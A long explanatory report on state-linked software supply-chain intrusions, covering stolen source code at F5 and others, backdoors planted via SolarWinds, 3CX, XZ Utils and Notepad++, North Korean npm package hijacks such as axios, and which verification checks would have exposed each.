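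The email also contained secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, and the intruders were trying to use them. In April CISA ordered federal agencies to go through their stolen correspondence with Microsoft and replace any credentials in it. Microsoft did not identify the repositories in its March update and has not publicly tied any new software flaw to them.

### F5

The Seattle company F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of equipment and software that sits between the internet and an organisation's servers. It spreads traffic among the servers and can control who connects. US senator Bill Cassidy wrote in a letter to the company that 85% of Fortune 500 companies use its products. NCSC's *Confirmed compromise of F5 network* warned that anyone who exploited these products might find passwords and keys stored on the device, move into the rest of the network and stay there.

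#### Discovery and delay

F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August 2025. Companies normally have four working days to tell investors about an incident once they decide that it matters. The Justice Department can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, and it did so on 12 September, according to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025). F5 told the public about the intrusion on 15 October and released software updates the same day.

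There is a good case for the delay, because an earlier announcement would have alerted attackers everywhere to unfixed flaws in BIG-IP when customers could do little about them. But the delay also meant that for 67 days after the discovery, most customers didn't know that an attacker had a list of those flaws.

#### The way in and the time inside

F5 has said only that the access was "long-term". Most of what the public knows beyond that comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. In a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025), people whom F5 had briefed said the intruders entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. F5 reportedly told customers that its staff had not followed the security guidelines the company gives customers. A spokesperson declined to comment.

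Late 2023 to August 2025 is more than a year and a half. That is compatible with the "at least 12 months" that F5 representatives told customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025), also from Bloomberg. Techzine's *Hackers were two years inside F5* says the intruders lay low for months so that the logs of their arrival would expire. That motive is hard to verify, since intruders can be idle for other reasons, but the logs would expire either way. In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), security chief Christopher Burger conceded that the company's controls had been "uneven" and based one of his reassurances on "available logs".

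#### What the intruders copied

The intruders got into F5's development environment for BIG-IP and a platform where its engineers store working knowledge. They took portions of the BIG-IP code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was working on. They also took files on a small percentage of customers, mostly internal notes about troubleshooting and requests. F5 found no evidence that they had accessed its financial or customer-support systems, or the code of NGINX, its widely used web server.

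It matters a great deal whether the intruders could also change the product. Schneier, in *Serious F5 Breach*, quotes a news report that they took control of the part of the network F5 uses to create and distribute updates. F5's filing makes the narrower claim that they had access to the development environment. Two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, found no evidence of tampering. F5 hired them, but their conclusion is still fairly reassuring because old and new copies of a program can be compared even after logs have expired.

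#### Who did it

F5 did not name the state it blamed, but Bloomberg's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) attributed the intrusion to China, citing people familiar with the matter. Hive Pro (2025), a security company, suspected UNC5221, a China-linked group associated with the BRICKSTORM backdoor, but had low confidence in the link. Some later accounts omit that caution, including Lowenstein Sandler's, which told clients that the intrusion "has been attributed" to a China-based group. China is the leading suspect, but the evidence is not public.

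#### The response

CISA's emergency directive, which gave federal agencies a week to install the updates, covered physical equipment, virtual devices and downloaded software, MeriTalk reported. A senior American official spoke of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). Britain's NCSC, by contrast, saw no indication that the theft had affected any customer's network, but it advised anyone who found a BIG-IP management page open to the internet to check for an intruder.

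Estimates of how many devices were exposed differ because they count different things. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* identified over 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP systems that could be reached from the internet. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, counted about 267,000 addresses where a BIG-IP system answered. Neither figure measures how many devices were vulnerable.

F5's updates fixed 44 flaws, including the ones in the stolen notes, according to BeyondMachines. Customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times by 22 October. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that F5 expected some disruption to sales and predicted mid-single-digit revenue growth, down from 10% the year before. F5's *Annual Report 2025* put the direct cost of the incident at $3 million for the financial year, which ended on 30 September, before most of the response.

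#### What 2026 has added

A week after the disclosure, F5 had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws described in the stolen files or leaking the files. Attacks on BIG-IP have continued since, and two in September 2026 raise the question of whether the theft helped the attackers.

Markovic (2026), in *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices*, reported that intruders were planting a program on devices running APM, the part of BIG-IP that controls who may log in. The program kept their backdoor in memory instead of on disk, so a file scan would miss it. Two weeks later, F5 fixed a zero-day in APM that attackers were already using. According to CESNET's *F5 BIG-IP opravuje aktivně zneužívanou zranitelnost*, the flaw let an outsider run code on the device without logging in, but only where APM itself issues access tokens. Constantin (2026), in *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day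 flaw in BIG-IP APM*, reported that more than 15,000 deployments were potentially at risk.

The zero-day affected the 17.1 and 17.5 series of BIG-IP, which F5 was already maintaining when it disclosed the theft, so the intruders may have copied the faulty code. But F5 found this flaw internally, according to Security NEXT's *「BIG-IP APM」に脆弱性、悪用を確認* (2026), and attackers had exploited serious BIG-IP flaws in 2020, 2022 and 2023 without any known help from stolen code. No public evidence connects either of the September attacks to the files taken from F5.

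### Why notes and secrets can be worth more than code

BIG-IP's source code is very large, and someone who steals it still has to find a mistake, work out whether an outsider can trigger it, and hope that nobody fixes it first. An engineer's note on an unfixed flaw may spare the thief most of this work, because the engineer may have recorded which part is faulty, how to reproduce the problem and how serious it is. The thief also learns from the note that the flaw is still open.

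The best-documented example involves Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had entered the restricted part of its bug database using the password of a trusted user, who had reused it on another website. The intruder read about 185 private reports, including 53 on severe flaws, 43 of which Mozilla had already fixed. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of the other ten to attack Firefox users through a Russian news site. Nobody has publicly tied the theft to a state. The intruder evidently found the bug reports worth stealing even though Firefox's source code was already public.

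Stolen notes on flaws lose their value quickly, because a flaw is of little use against a customer who has installed the fix. The intruder had less than a week to use two of the ten Firefox flaws and almost a year to use another. Stolen code stays useful longer, because the intruder can keep finding new flaws in it. The F5 updates therefore dealt with the stolen notes much better than with the stolen code.

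Secrets need even less skill to use. A working password lets the thief in immediately and keeps working until somebody changes it. The Cloudflare intrusion followed a series of such thefts. Okta concluded that its intruder had probably obtained a company password through an employee's personal Google account. That password gave access to Okta's customer-support files, which contained Cloudflare's credentials. Those credentials gave access to Cloudflare's repositories, which contained more secrets. At Microsoft, the intruders got from the first theft to the repositories through email.

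Finding every copy of a secret is difficult. A developer who deletes a password from a program leaves it in the repository's history, and a customer who emails one to a supplier cannot control how long the supplier keeps the message. The only reliable remedy is to change the secret, but even a security company can miss some, as Cloudflare did with four credentials.

### Does stolen code lead to new attacks?

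Reading source code can help people find flaws in software. In February 2004, part of the Windows 2000 source code leaked onto the internet, and within days somebody published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5 that they had found by reading it. They pointed to the faulty lines, so the leak clearly led to the discovery. However, the leak was public and no state was involved.

None of the five cases above has produced public proof of the same kind. In the documented links, intruders used stolen secrets to get from Okta to Cloudflare and from Microsoft's mailboxes to its repositories. The claim that code stolen in Aurora supplied later zero-days is an inference, as is any link between the F5 theft and the attacks of September 2026. The NSA documents are good evidence of intent, because they show that at least one agency thought this material would help it exploit a company's products.

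Proof of any gain may simply be hard to get. An exploit shows which flaw it uses but not how its author found the flaw. Reuters reported in 2017 that intruders had copied Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws four years earlier. Former employees said that the company had compared the stolen reports with later attacks. Some of the flaws had turned up in attacks, but Microsoft concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere.

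The evidence suggests that stolen source code does not explain the attacks on Exchange servers that began in early January 2021, even though the SolarWinds intruders had taken Exchange code from Microsoft's repositories only weeks earlier. Microsoft blamed the attacks, which used previously unknown flaws, on a Chinese group called Hafnium, while the code thieves were Russian. A Taiwanese researcher known as Orange Tsai had also found the main flaw in December 2020 by studying the commercially available product.

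His discovery supports the usual counter-argument that keeping code secret provides little protection. Anyone can read the source of Linux, which runs much of the internet, and organisations defend Linux machines well enough to depend on them. Microsoft took this position in 2020. It lets employees throughout the company read its code and plans its security on the assumption that attackers have read it too, so it did not regard intruders viewing the code as an added risk. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

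The rule makes an exception for the key, and real repositories sometimes contain keys. SC Media raised this problem in response to Microsoft's statement, and also the concern that code can reveal weak points in a company's defences. Microsoft's argument is convincing only for companies that keep secrets out of their code, which Microsoft appears to have done, based on its own check.

Another weakness in the comparison with open source is that many of the people who find flaws in public code will report them, whereas a spy who steals private code will not. Making code public doesn't guarantee that flaws are reported quickly. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Still, a company that has always expected outsiders to read its code has probably had more of its mistakes pointed out than one that hasn't.

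The value of stolen code also depends on how quickly the company can repair its product. Prince and colleagues considered Cloudflare's code less precious than that of companies that distribute software to users. They did not say why, but one likely reason is that Cloudflare runs its own code and can fix a flaw everywhere as soon as it finds one. F5 has to persuade thousands of customers to install each fix, so a thief who finds a flaw in the stolen code can keep using it against customers who are slow to update. After the theft, F5 kept its outside reviewers and promised a bug bounty, which pays members of the public who report flaws.

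## How have intruders planted malicious code in trusted software from the inside?

An intruder who can alter a company's software does not need to search it for flaws, because customers will install the intruder's code themselves. Intruders have planted code in SolarWinds' software through a build server, in 3CX's through another company's program, and in XZ Utils by becoming a maintainer, and have delivered it to Notepad++ users through a rented web server.

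### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Orion needs wide access to those networks, so anyone who controls Orion has that access too.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the intruders probably had access to SolarWinds by September 2019, and the company's chief executive later said the first signs dated from January of that year. Nobody has publicly established how they got in. In October 2019 SolarWinds sent customers an update containing the intruders' test code, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The test code went unnoticed and appears to have been a rehearsal.

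CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool they used next. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, found the tool on a build server. SUNSPOT checked every second whether the server had begun to compile a program, or turn its source code into something a computer can run. If the program was Orion, SUNSPOT swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor called SUNBURST, then restored the original when the build ended. The altered file existed only on the build server during a build, so a developer who opened the repository before or after would have seen the proper code.

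The intruders took care not to break a build, since developers investigate errors. SUNSPOT first confirmed that the original file was the exact version it was designed to replace. The added code also suppressed any compiler warnings it might have triggered.

SolarWinds signed the altered updates and distributed them from March 2020, and it estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one. SecurityWeek reported early on that only a few hundred of them received further malicious tools. In February 2021 the White House gave a lower figure of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. By that count, the intruders apparently did nothing more with the backdoor at over 99% of the organisations that installed it. Microsoft was among the victims, and the intruders viewed some of its source code.

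FireEye, a security firm that used Orion, discovered the backdoor while investigating the theft of its hacking tools. Its staff had noticed that someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. They traced the intrusion to Orion, took the program apart and announced their findings on 13 December 2020. SolarWinds had missed at least two chances to find the backdoor sooner. SC Media reported that two earlier customer support inquiries appeared, in hindsight, to have been about the attack.

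CrowdStrike named no culprit at first. Kaspersky found that SUNBURST shared features with an older backdoor called Kazuar, as Rapid7 (2021) noted. Some analysts had linked Kazuar to Turla, the Russian group that had used Iranian servers. American officials connect Turla to the FSB, but in April 2021 the American government attributed the campaign with high confidence to another Russian service, the SVR. The shared features therefore suggested the right country but probably the wrong agency. Britain called the SVR's responsibility "highly likely", and Microsoft's president told senators that his company had found no evidence pointing to anyone else. Russia denied involvement. The governments kept most of their evidence secret, but this is one of the firmer attributions of a supply-chain compromise.

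### 3CX

3CX makes a phone and video-calling application. It claims more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

The intrusion began at a different company, Trading Technologies, which makes software for financial traders. The company retired its X_TRADER program in April 2020 but left it on its website. In November 2021 intruders signed a tampered copy with the company's certificate. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* reports that 97 people downloaded the program between then and July 2022.

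A 3CX employee was among those who installed it on a personal computer. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, the malware gave the intruders administrator-level access to that computer, and Mandiant concluded that they had stolen the employee's work login from it. Two days after infecting the computer, they entered 3CX's network. They collected more credentials there and eventually reached the systems that build the Windows and Mac versions of the application.

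Mandiant described the 3CX compromise as the first time it had found concrete evidence of one supply-chain attack leading to another. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that Trading Technologies rejected the term because it had never supplied 3CX with anything. The objection had some merit, since even a thorough check of 3CX's suppliers would not have found X_TRADER, which was on a computer that 3CX didn't own.

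Customers began downloading the tampered 3CX application in March 2023, but there is no public count of how many did. The application fetched a program that collected system information and browser history, but few victims seem to have received anything worse. Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* found a much more capable backdoor on fewer than ten machines, and noted that the intruders were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* reports that they were also interested in the defence sector. Zero Day found no evidence that the intruders had stolen any cryptocurrency before they were exposed.

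The X_TRADER victims may also have been valuable targets. At least four customers of the security firm Symantec installed the program, including one energy organisation in the United States and one in Europe. It is not publicly known what, if anything, the intruders did there.

Security products on customers' machines exposed the 3CX attack. Some customers reported alerts on 3CX's forum about a week before the disclosure, and its staff suggested that they contact the security product's maker. On 29 March, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Sophos published warnings, and 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day.

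Mandiant, which 3CX had hired, linked the intruders to North Korea with high confidence. Kaspersky blamed Lazarus, a North Korean group, with medium to high confidence. In 2020 Kaspersky had found the same capable backdoor at a cryptocurrency company in Southeast Asia, on a machine that also had AppleJeus, a backdoor that analysts attribute to Lazarus. Kaspersky also found overlapping servers and similar loading code, but warned that the code was based on a public project that others had used. The firms' agreement adds some support because they see different customers' machines, but much of Kaspersky's case depends on earlier attributions to Lazarus being right.

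### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless patch. Hundreds more followed over the next two years.

In the spring of 2022, other strangers complained on the project's mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. After Collin mentioned his mental health, "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy, told him "the community desires more" and suggested he hand over part of the work. Kaspersky's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* notes that these two and Jia Tan made similar spelling and grammar mistakes and had similar email addresses. They were probably one person or one team.

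Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows that Collin gradually gave in and let Jia Tan take a larger role. By September 2022, Jia Tan was telling users what the next release would contain. In November, Collin arranged for him to receive bug reports, and on 30 December Jia Tan added changes directly to the repository. In June 2023, another stranger, "Hans Jansen", contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor would later use.

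#### The backdoor and its discovery

Jia Tan inserted the backdoor in two parts in February and March 2024. He put most of it in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. Test files for a compression program are often deliberately damaged, so nobody expects to be able to read them. He put the script that activated the hidden code only in the release archives. Linux distributions (the projects that assemble and ship Linux systems) download and compile these packaged copies of the source.

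Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the script acted only when someone was compiling XZ for one of the main families of Linux distributions. Freund thought this was meant to frustrate investigators. The finished backdoor interfered with OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. Later analysis showed that only someone with a particular secret key could use the backdoor, and that they could run commands without logging in.

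Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on databases and says he is not a security researcher, noticed that logins on his test systems were using a lot of processor time. With the altered XZ installed, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a debugging tool. Jia Tan had already tried to hide those errors by releasing a second version, and in the last week of March several accounts were pressing Debian, a major distribution, to adopt it. Freund published his findings on 29 March.

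By then, distributions had put the altered versions mostly into pre-release systems. There is no public count of the machines that received them and no confirmed case of anyone using the backdoor. If Freund had not investigated a half-second delay, the backdoor might have reached a large share of the world's Linux servers.

#### Was a state behind it?

No government has publicly attributed the attack. The main argument that a state was responsible is how the operation was carried out. Someone spent more than two years earning trust with no visible reward, used several identities that seem to have no history outside the affair, and built a backdoor that no rival could use. Costin Raiu, a former Kaspersky researcher, told *Wired* in 2024 that he thought a state-backed group was responsible. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the effort "abnormally sophisticated"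 in *The Intercept* (2024) but saw no indication yet of who had sponsored it.

Kaspersky thought that one person or a small team could have done all this. It also suggested that Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom a small team recruited or manipulated in early 2024. The malicious changes came from his account at hours when he had rarely worked before. This fits the idea that he was recruited or manipulated, but he might also have been in a hurry, or a colleague might have been using the account. The execution was also clumsy in places, causing the slow logins and errors that gave the backdoor away.

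The evidence of Jia Tan's location is weak. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), Alejandro Colomar counted 676 changes by Jia Tan with a clock set to Beijing's time zone, which several other capitals share. Another 14 had clocks set two or three hours ahead of universal time, and some analysts thought someone in eastern Europe had made these by mistake. But a review by Tukaani, the project behind XZ Utils, gave mundane explanations, such as one developer recording a change in another's name with permission. Collin is Finnish, and Finland's clocks are two hours ahead in winter and three in summer, so the 14 changes may have been recorded on his computer. Whoever used the name Jia Tan could also have set a false time zone for the other 676.

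The Nightly's *Chinese government official's son gloats about multi-year hack on Australian intelligence agencies* reported that a Chinese citizen, whose father it said was a senior official, had boasted in a chat room of being responsible for the hack. Nobody has publicly confirmed the claim, and chat-room boasts are unreliable.

Unlike in the other cases, investigators have no known victims whose identity might suggest a motive, and no public link to another group's malware or servers. It is reasonable to guess that a state was responsible, but there is no good basis for naming one.

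### Notepad++

Notepad++ is a free text and code editor for Windows, popular with developers and run by Don Ho, who is based in France. When the program looks for an update, it gets the download address for the new version from the project's website. The intruders took over the server that supplied this address, without changing the program's code. The server belonged to Hostinger, a Lithuanian company that rents space on shared servers. The intruders could then direct chosen users to their own server, which supplied a malicious installer.

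Ho dates the start of the attack to June 2025. On 2 September Hostinger updated the server during scheduled maintenance and apparently shut the intruders out without knowing they were there. But they still had credentials for an internal service, which let them redirect traffic until Hostinger changed the credentials on 2 December. It isn't clear whether they used this access until then. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces Ho's statement, which cites a security expert's view that the attacks stopped on 10 November.

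Ho told Reuters that he could not see how many people had downloaded the false updates (*Popular open source coding application targeted in Chinese linked supply chain attack*, 2026). Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identified about a dozen targeted machines in the company's own data. They belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT provider in Vietnam, and individuals in El Salvador, Vietnam and Australia. Kaspersky says that its products blocked these attacks, so these were targets rather than confirmed victims. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three organisations with interests in East Asia that had security incidents that might be connected to the attack.

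Here the intruders chose their targets before sending the false update, whereas at SolarWinds they sent the backdoor to everyone and then chose whom to exploit. Nearly everyone who received the false update was therefore someone they wanted to spy on, and there were far fewer copies for anyone to find. A user still described the malicious updates' strange behaviour on the project's forum, and other researchers reported hijacked traffic. Hostinger noticed suspicious activity on 1 December, and Beaumont wrote about the incidents the next day. Ho strengthened the updater on 9 December and published the full account on 2 February 2026.

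Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-aligned group, and said no single clue was decisive. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* agreed with moderate to high confidence, but it was only partly independent because it drew on others' public reporting as well as its own research. Windows Report's *Notepad++ Updates Hijacked in State-Sponsored Attack, Developers Respond* said Beaumont had linked the attack to a different Chinese group, Violet Typhoon. Kaspersky named no group and said only that one technique was common among Chinese-speaking attackers. The link to China is therefore better supported than the link to Lotus Blossom. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters.

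### Which checks would have exposed them?

People discovered all four attacks after the altered software had reached a user's machine, usually because it behaved oddly there. Four kinds of check might have caught some of the attacks earlier.

| Check | SolarWinds | 3CX | XZ Utils | Notepad++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the source code | No | Probably not | Possibly | No |
| Checking the signature | No | No | No | Yes |
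| Checking build provenance | No | Probably not | Yes, under a strict rule | Yes |
| Rebuilding from the repository and comparing | Yes | Probably | Yes | Only with a copy of the false installer |

#### Source review

Source code review would not have found the SolarWinds backdoor. It probably would have missed the one at 3CX too, because the intruders compromised 3CX's build systems, though the company has not published exactly how they altered the application. The Notepad++ repository also contained no malicious code, but a careful reviewer might have noticed that the updater did too little to verify what it downloaded.

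It is hardest to judge whether a reviewer could have caught the backdoor in XZ. The script that activated it was absent from the repository, and the rest of it looked like damaged test files. Freund pointed out that no test in the first altered version used those files, which a suspicious reviewer could have noticed. But the project had only two maintainers, and one of them, under the name Jia Tan, had added the backdoor.

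#### Signed releases

To sign a release, a publisher computes a fingerprint of the file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The user's computer uses the matching public key to check that the signature was made with that private key and that the file's fingerprint is still the same. A signature can therefore reveal only changes made after signing.

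SolarWinds unknowingly signed SUNBURST, and the tampered X_TRADER also had a valid signature. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both altered releases, so their signatures were genuine too.

Software may also fail to check a signature properly. The intruders at 3CX hid code by adding it to a file that Microsoft had already signed, and Windows still accepted the signature, as the analyst Will Dormann pointed out. Microsoft had issued a fix for this weakness in 2013 but left it optional.

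An ordinary signature check would have stopped only the Notepad++ attack, because the intruders there had no access to Ho's signing key. Since version 8.8.9, the updater has verified the installer's signature and certificate. Ho also planned to make it reject unsigned responses from the update server, starting with version 8.9.2.

#### Build provenance

A provenance record identifies the repository, the exact version of the source and the service that built the software. In stronger forms, the build service writes and signs the record, so a developer can't fill it in by hand.

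Build records could have exposed the XZ backdoor if distributions had accepted only archives made by an automated service from the public repository. Jia Tan would then have had to leave out the script or put it in the repository, where anyone could read it. The false Notepad++ installers would have had no valid record. With X_TRADER, a record might have led someone to ask why a program the company had retired 19 months earlier had a new build.

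At SolarWinds, though, the record would not have helped, because the intruders changed the file on the build server during the build. The record would still have correctly listed the repository, version and build server. SLSA's stricter levels deal with this partly by requiring a separate, temporary environment for each build. SUNSPOT restarted whenever its server did, but it would have had trouble surviving if SolarWinds had discarded the machine after every build.

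#### Reproducible builds

Two computers that compile the same source often produce slightly different files, because the build may record the time, the name of a folder or the order in which it read the source files. Developers make a build reproducible by removing these differences. Anyone with the source and the same tools can then repeat the build and compare the fingerprints of the resulting files. If they don't match, someone may have tampered with one of the builds.

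Building the software a second time and comparing the results would have exposed the malicious code in SolarWinds's software, provided that the second build ran on a machine the intruders hadn't reached. It would probably have exposed the code in 3CX's software for the same reason. Only the companies themselves could have done this check, because outsiders didn't have the source code. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

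Comparing two people's builds would have exposed the XZ backdoor only if one of them had started from the repository and the other from the release archive. If both had compiled the archive, both would have run the hidden script, and their matching fingerprints would have falsely reassured them. Even a comparison with the repository would not expose a backdoor that a maintainer wrote directly into the public source, since every honest rebuild would contain it.

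A copy of Notepad++ rebuilt from source would have differed from the false installer, but the intruders sent that installer to so few people that nobody checking the official download would have seen it. One remedy is for the publisher to list every release's fingerprint in a public log and for the updater to refuse any file that isn't listed. An intruder would then have to list a false update in the log, where anyone could see it, before the updater would accept it.

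## How do North Korean groups reach developers through open-source packages?

Intruders had to break into a company to tamper with SolarWinds' or 3CX's software. With a popular open-source package, taking over one volunteer's account may be enough to reach millions of computers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each blamed North Korean groups for taking over such accounts in 2025 and 2026. North Korean groups also pose as recruiters and get developers to run malicious code.

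### How the attacks work

Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote, called dependencies, and those packages have dependencies of their own. Someone who installs one package may receive hundreds, and will probably never read any of their code.

A typical attack has five steps:

1. The intruders choose someone who can publish a widely used package and contact them under a false identity, perhaps as a company founder or as the registry's support staff.
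2. They persuade the maintainer to install a program or enter a password on a fake website, which gives them access to the maintainer's account.
3. They publish a new version of the package from that account. Often they leave the package's own code alone and add a dependency that they wrote themselves, so the only visible change is one extra line in a list.
4. Other people's computers download the new version. Many projects accept minor updates automatically, and an installation script can run the malicious code at once.
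5. The code searches the computer for secrets and cryptocurrency wallets and sends the intruders what it finds. It may also install a backdoor.

### Axios

JavaScript programs use a package called axios to request data from websites and other online services. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* puts its downloads at more than 100 million a week, while Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* puts them at over 300 million.

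About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes Saayman's account of what followed. The strangers invited him to a Slack group chat with the company's branding. Supposed colleagues shared LinkedIn posts there, and some profiles appeared to belong to other open-source maintainers. The strangers then arranged a Microsoft Teams call, which several people seemed to attend. During the call, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it was related to Teams and installed the missing item, which gave the intruders remote control of his computer.

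Saayman's timeline, in universal time, shows how quickly they used it:

- **30 March 2026, 05:57.** The intruders published a new package called plain-crypto-js, at first in a harmless version.
- **31 March, 00:21.** They published a version of axios that had a malicious plain-crypto-js as a dependency.
- **About 01:00.** They did the same to an older series of axios that some projects still used. Outsiders noticed and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, and the intruders deleted them from Saayman's account.
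- **01:38.** Another maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, proposed a change to mark the new versions as unsafe, told users about the deleted warnings and contacted npm.
- **03:15.** npm removed both versions of axios. It removed plain-crypto-js 14 minutes later.

The first malicious version was online for just under three hours. Datadog Security Labs explained that DigitalBrainJS could do little to shorten that time because the stolen account had greater rights over the project than his, so he could not shut the intruders out or stop them from undoing his fixes. The intruders had also published plain-crypto-js some 18 hours early because automatic scanners treat brand-new packages as suspicious, according to United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*.

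Saayman wrote afterwards that he used two-factor login on practically everything. But he also had a long-lived npm token, which lets anyone who holds it publish without logging in. Genuine releases in the current series came from an automated pipeline that gave each one a signed link to its build. Endor Labs found that the intruders had published the malicious version by hand with a stolen token, and that the GitHub repository contained no matching change. The malicious version was easy to tell apart from a real one, but npm accepted it and most users' software didn't check.

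#### Who installed it?

SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the first confirmed infection came 89 seconds after the malicious release. That is too fast for a person to have read an announcement and installed the update, so an automated system probably installed it.

Amazon's figure of 100 million axios downloads a week works out to about 1.8 million in three hours. The number of infected computers was probably far smaller. The weekly figure covers every version of axios, and many projects keep a lockfile, a list of the exact versions they use, so they don't pick up a new version until somebody updates the list. A single company's build system may also download the same package hundreds of times a day. But one infected build system can hold a whole company's secrets, so counting machines could also understate the damage.

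On the day of the attack, Google attributed it to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, according to Axios' *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack* (2026). Saayman said the method matched one in an earlier Google report on how UNC1069 deceives people in the cryptocurrency business. Microsoft calls the group behind the axios attack Sapphire Sleet and says its activity overlaps with UNC1069's.

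### Amazon's case against Sapphire Sleet

On 8 September 2025, six months before the axios attack, someone altered 18 other npm packages. The best known were debug, which helps developers trace errors, and chalk, which colours text on screen. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the altered versions were available for about two and a half hours, and that debug alone had about 358 million weekly downloads. The Hacker News' *Amazon Links Debug and Chalk npm Hijack to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (2026) reports that the intruders tricked a maintainer with a fake npm website and added a script that stole from cryptocurrency wallets. The security firm Wiz estimated that the altered packages reached one in ten cloud environments. The Security Alliance, a non-profit that tracks cryptocurrency crime, initially counted less than $50 in stolen coins.

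Early reports named no state, and for ten months the attack looked like ordinary theft. On 29 July 2026, Amazon attributed with medium confidence the attacks involving debug, chalk, axios and a little-known package called typo-crypto to the North Korean group Sapphire Sleet.

Amazon traced the axios attack to an internet domain registered in 2025, and from there to typo-crypto, where someone had added a malicious file named after a well-known library in March 2025. The file did nothing until it received a particular input, then downloaded more malware suited to the victim's operating system. Few people had downloaded it, so Amazon thinks the group was testing its methods. Across all four packages, Amazon cites reused code, similar servers controlling the malware, and shared techniques such as scripts that run during installation.

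This evidence supports some of the links better than others. Google and Microsoft had already attributed axios to the same or an overlapping group. For typo-crypto, Amazon published the domain, a server address and file fingerprints that other analysts can check. It published nothing similar for debug and chalk and didn't say which code they shared with the others, so outsiders mostly have to take its word for that link. The malware also differed. The script in debug and chalk stole from wallets, while the one in axios gave the intruders control of the computer. Criminals deceive maintainers and alter packages too, as TeamPCP has done with developer tools, so a similar method is weak evidence of a link.

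Amazon initially announced that the group had deceived a trusted maintainer in every case, and Defense One's *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (2026) repeated this. On 11 August Amazon clarified that it meant only debug, chalk and axios. It did not change the attribution.

In *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026), Cris Thomas of the security firm Semgrep argued that attribution is best left to governments and law enforcement rather than companies. He thought defenders benefit from distinguishing one group's techniques from another's, but that the group's nationality matters less to them. A company does have to remove the malware whoever wrote it, but knowing who wrote it can affect what else the company looks for. A firm that installed the altered debug package in 2025 may have checked only for stolen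 cryptocurrency. If the intruders belong to a group that also plants backdoors, the firm has a reason to check for those as well.

### Mastra and the Rust packages

Mastra is an open-source framework for building AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks. Microsoft (2026) reported that on 17 June 2026 intruders used one maintainer's npm account to publish altered versions of more than 140 Mastra packages. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports that this took 45 minutes and that the packages had about 8 million weekly downloads. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) puts weekly downloads at just over 1.1 million, though neither figure is a count of victims.

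The maintainer was a current Mastra employee. According to Mastra's explanation, relayed by the security company Penligent, the employee got a message from a LinkedIn account the intruders had already hijacked, and clicked a suspicious link during a call. Maintainers of other well-known projects had reported similar approaches.

The attack closely resembled the one on axios. The intruders again left the packages' own code alone and added a dependency, this time an imitation of a popular date library. They first published a harmless version of the imitation, then altered Mastra about 18 hours later, almost exactly the same interval as with axios. They also published the new Mastra versions by hand, which led Microsoft to discover the attack because earlier releases had come from an automated pipeline.

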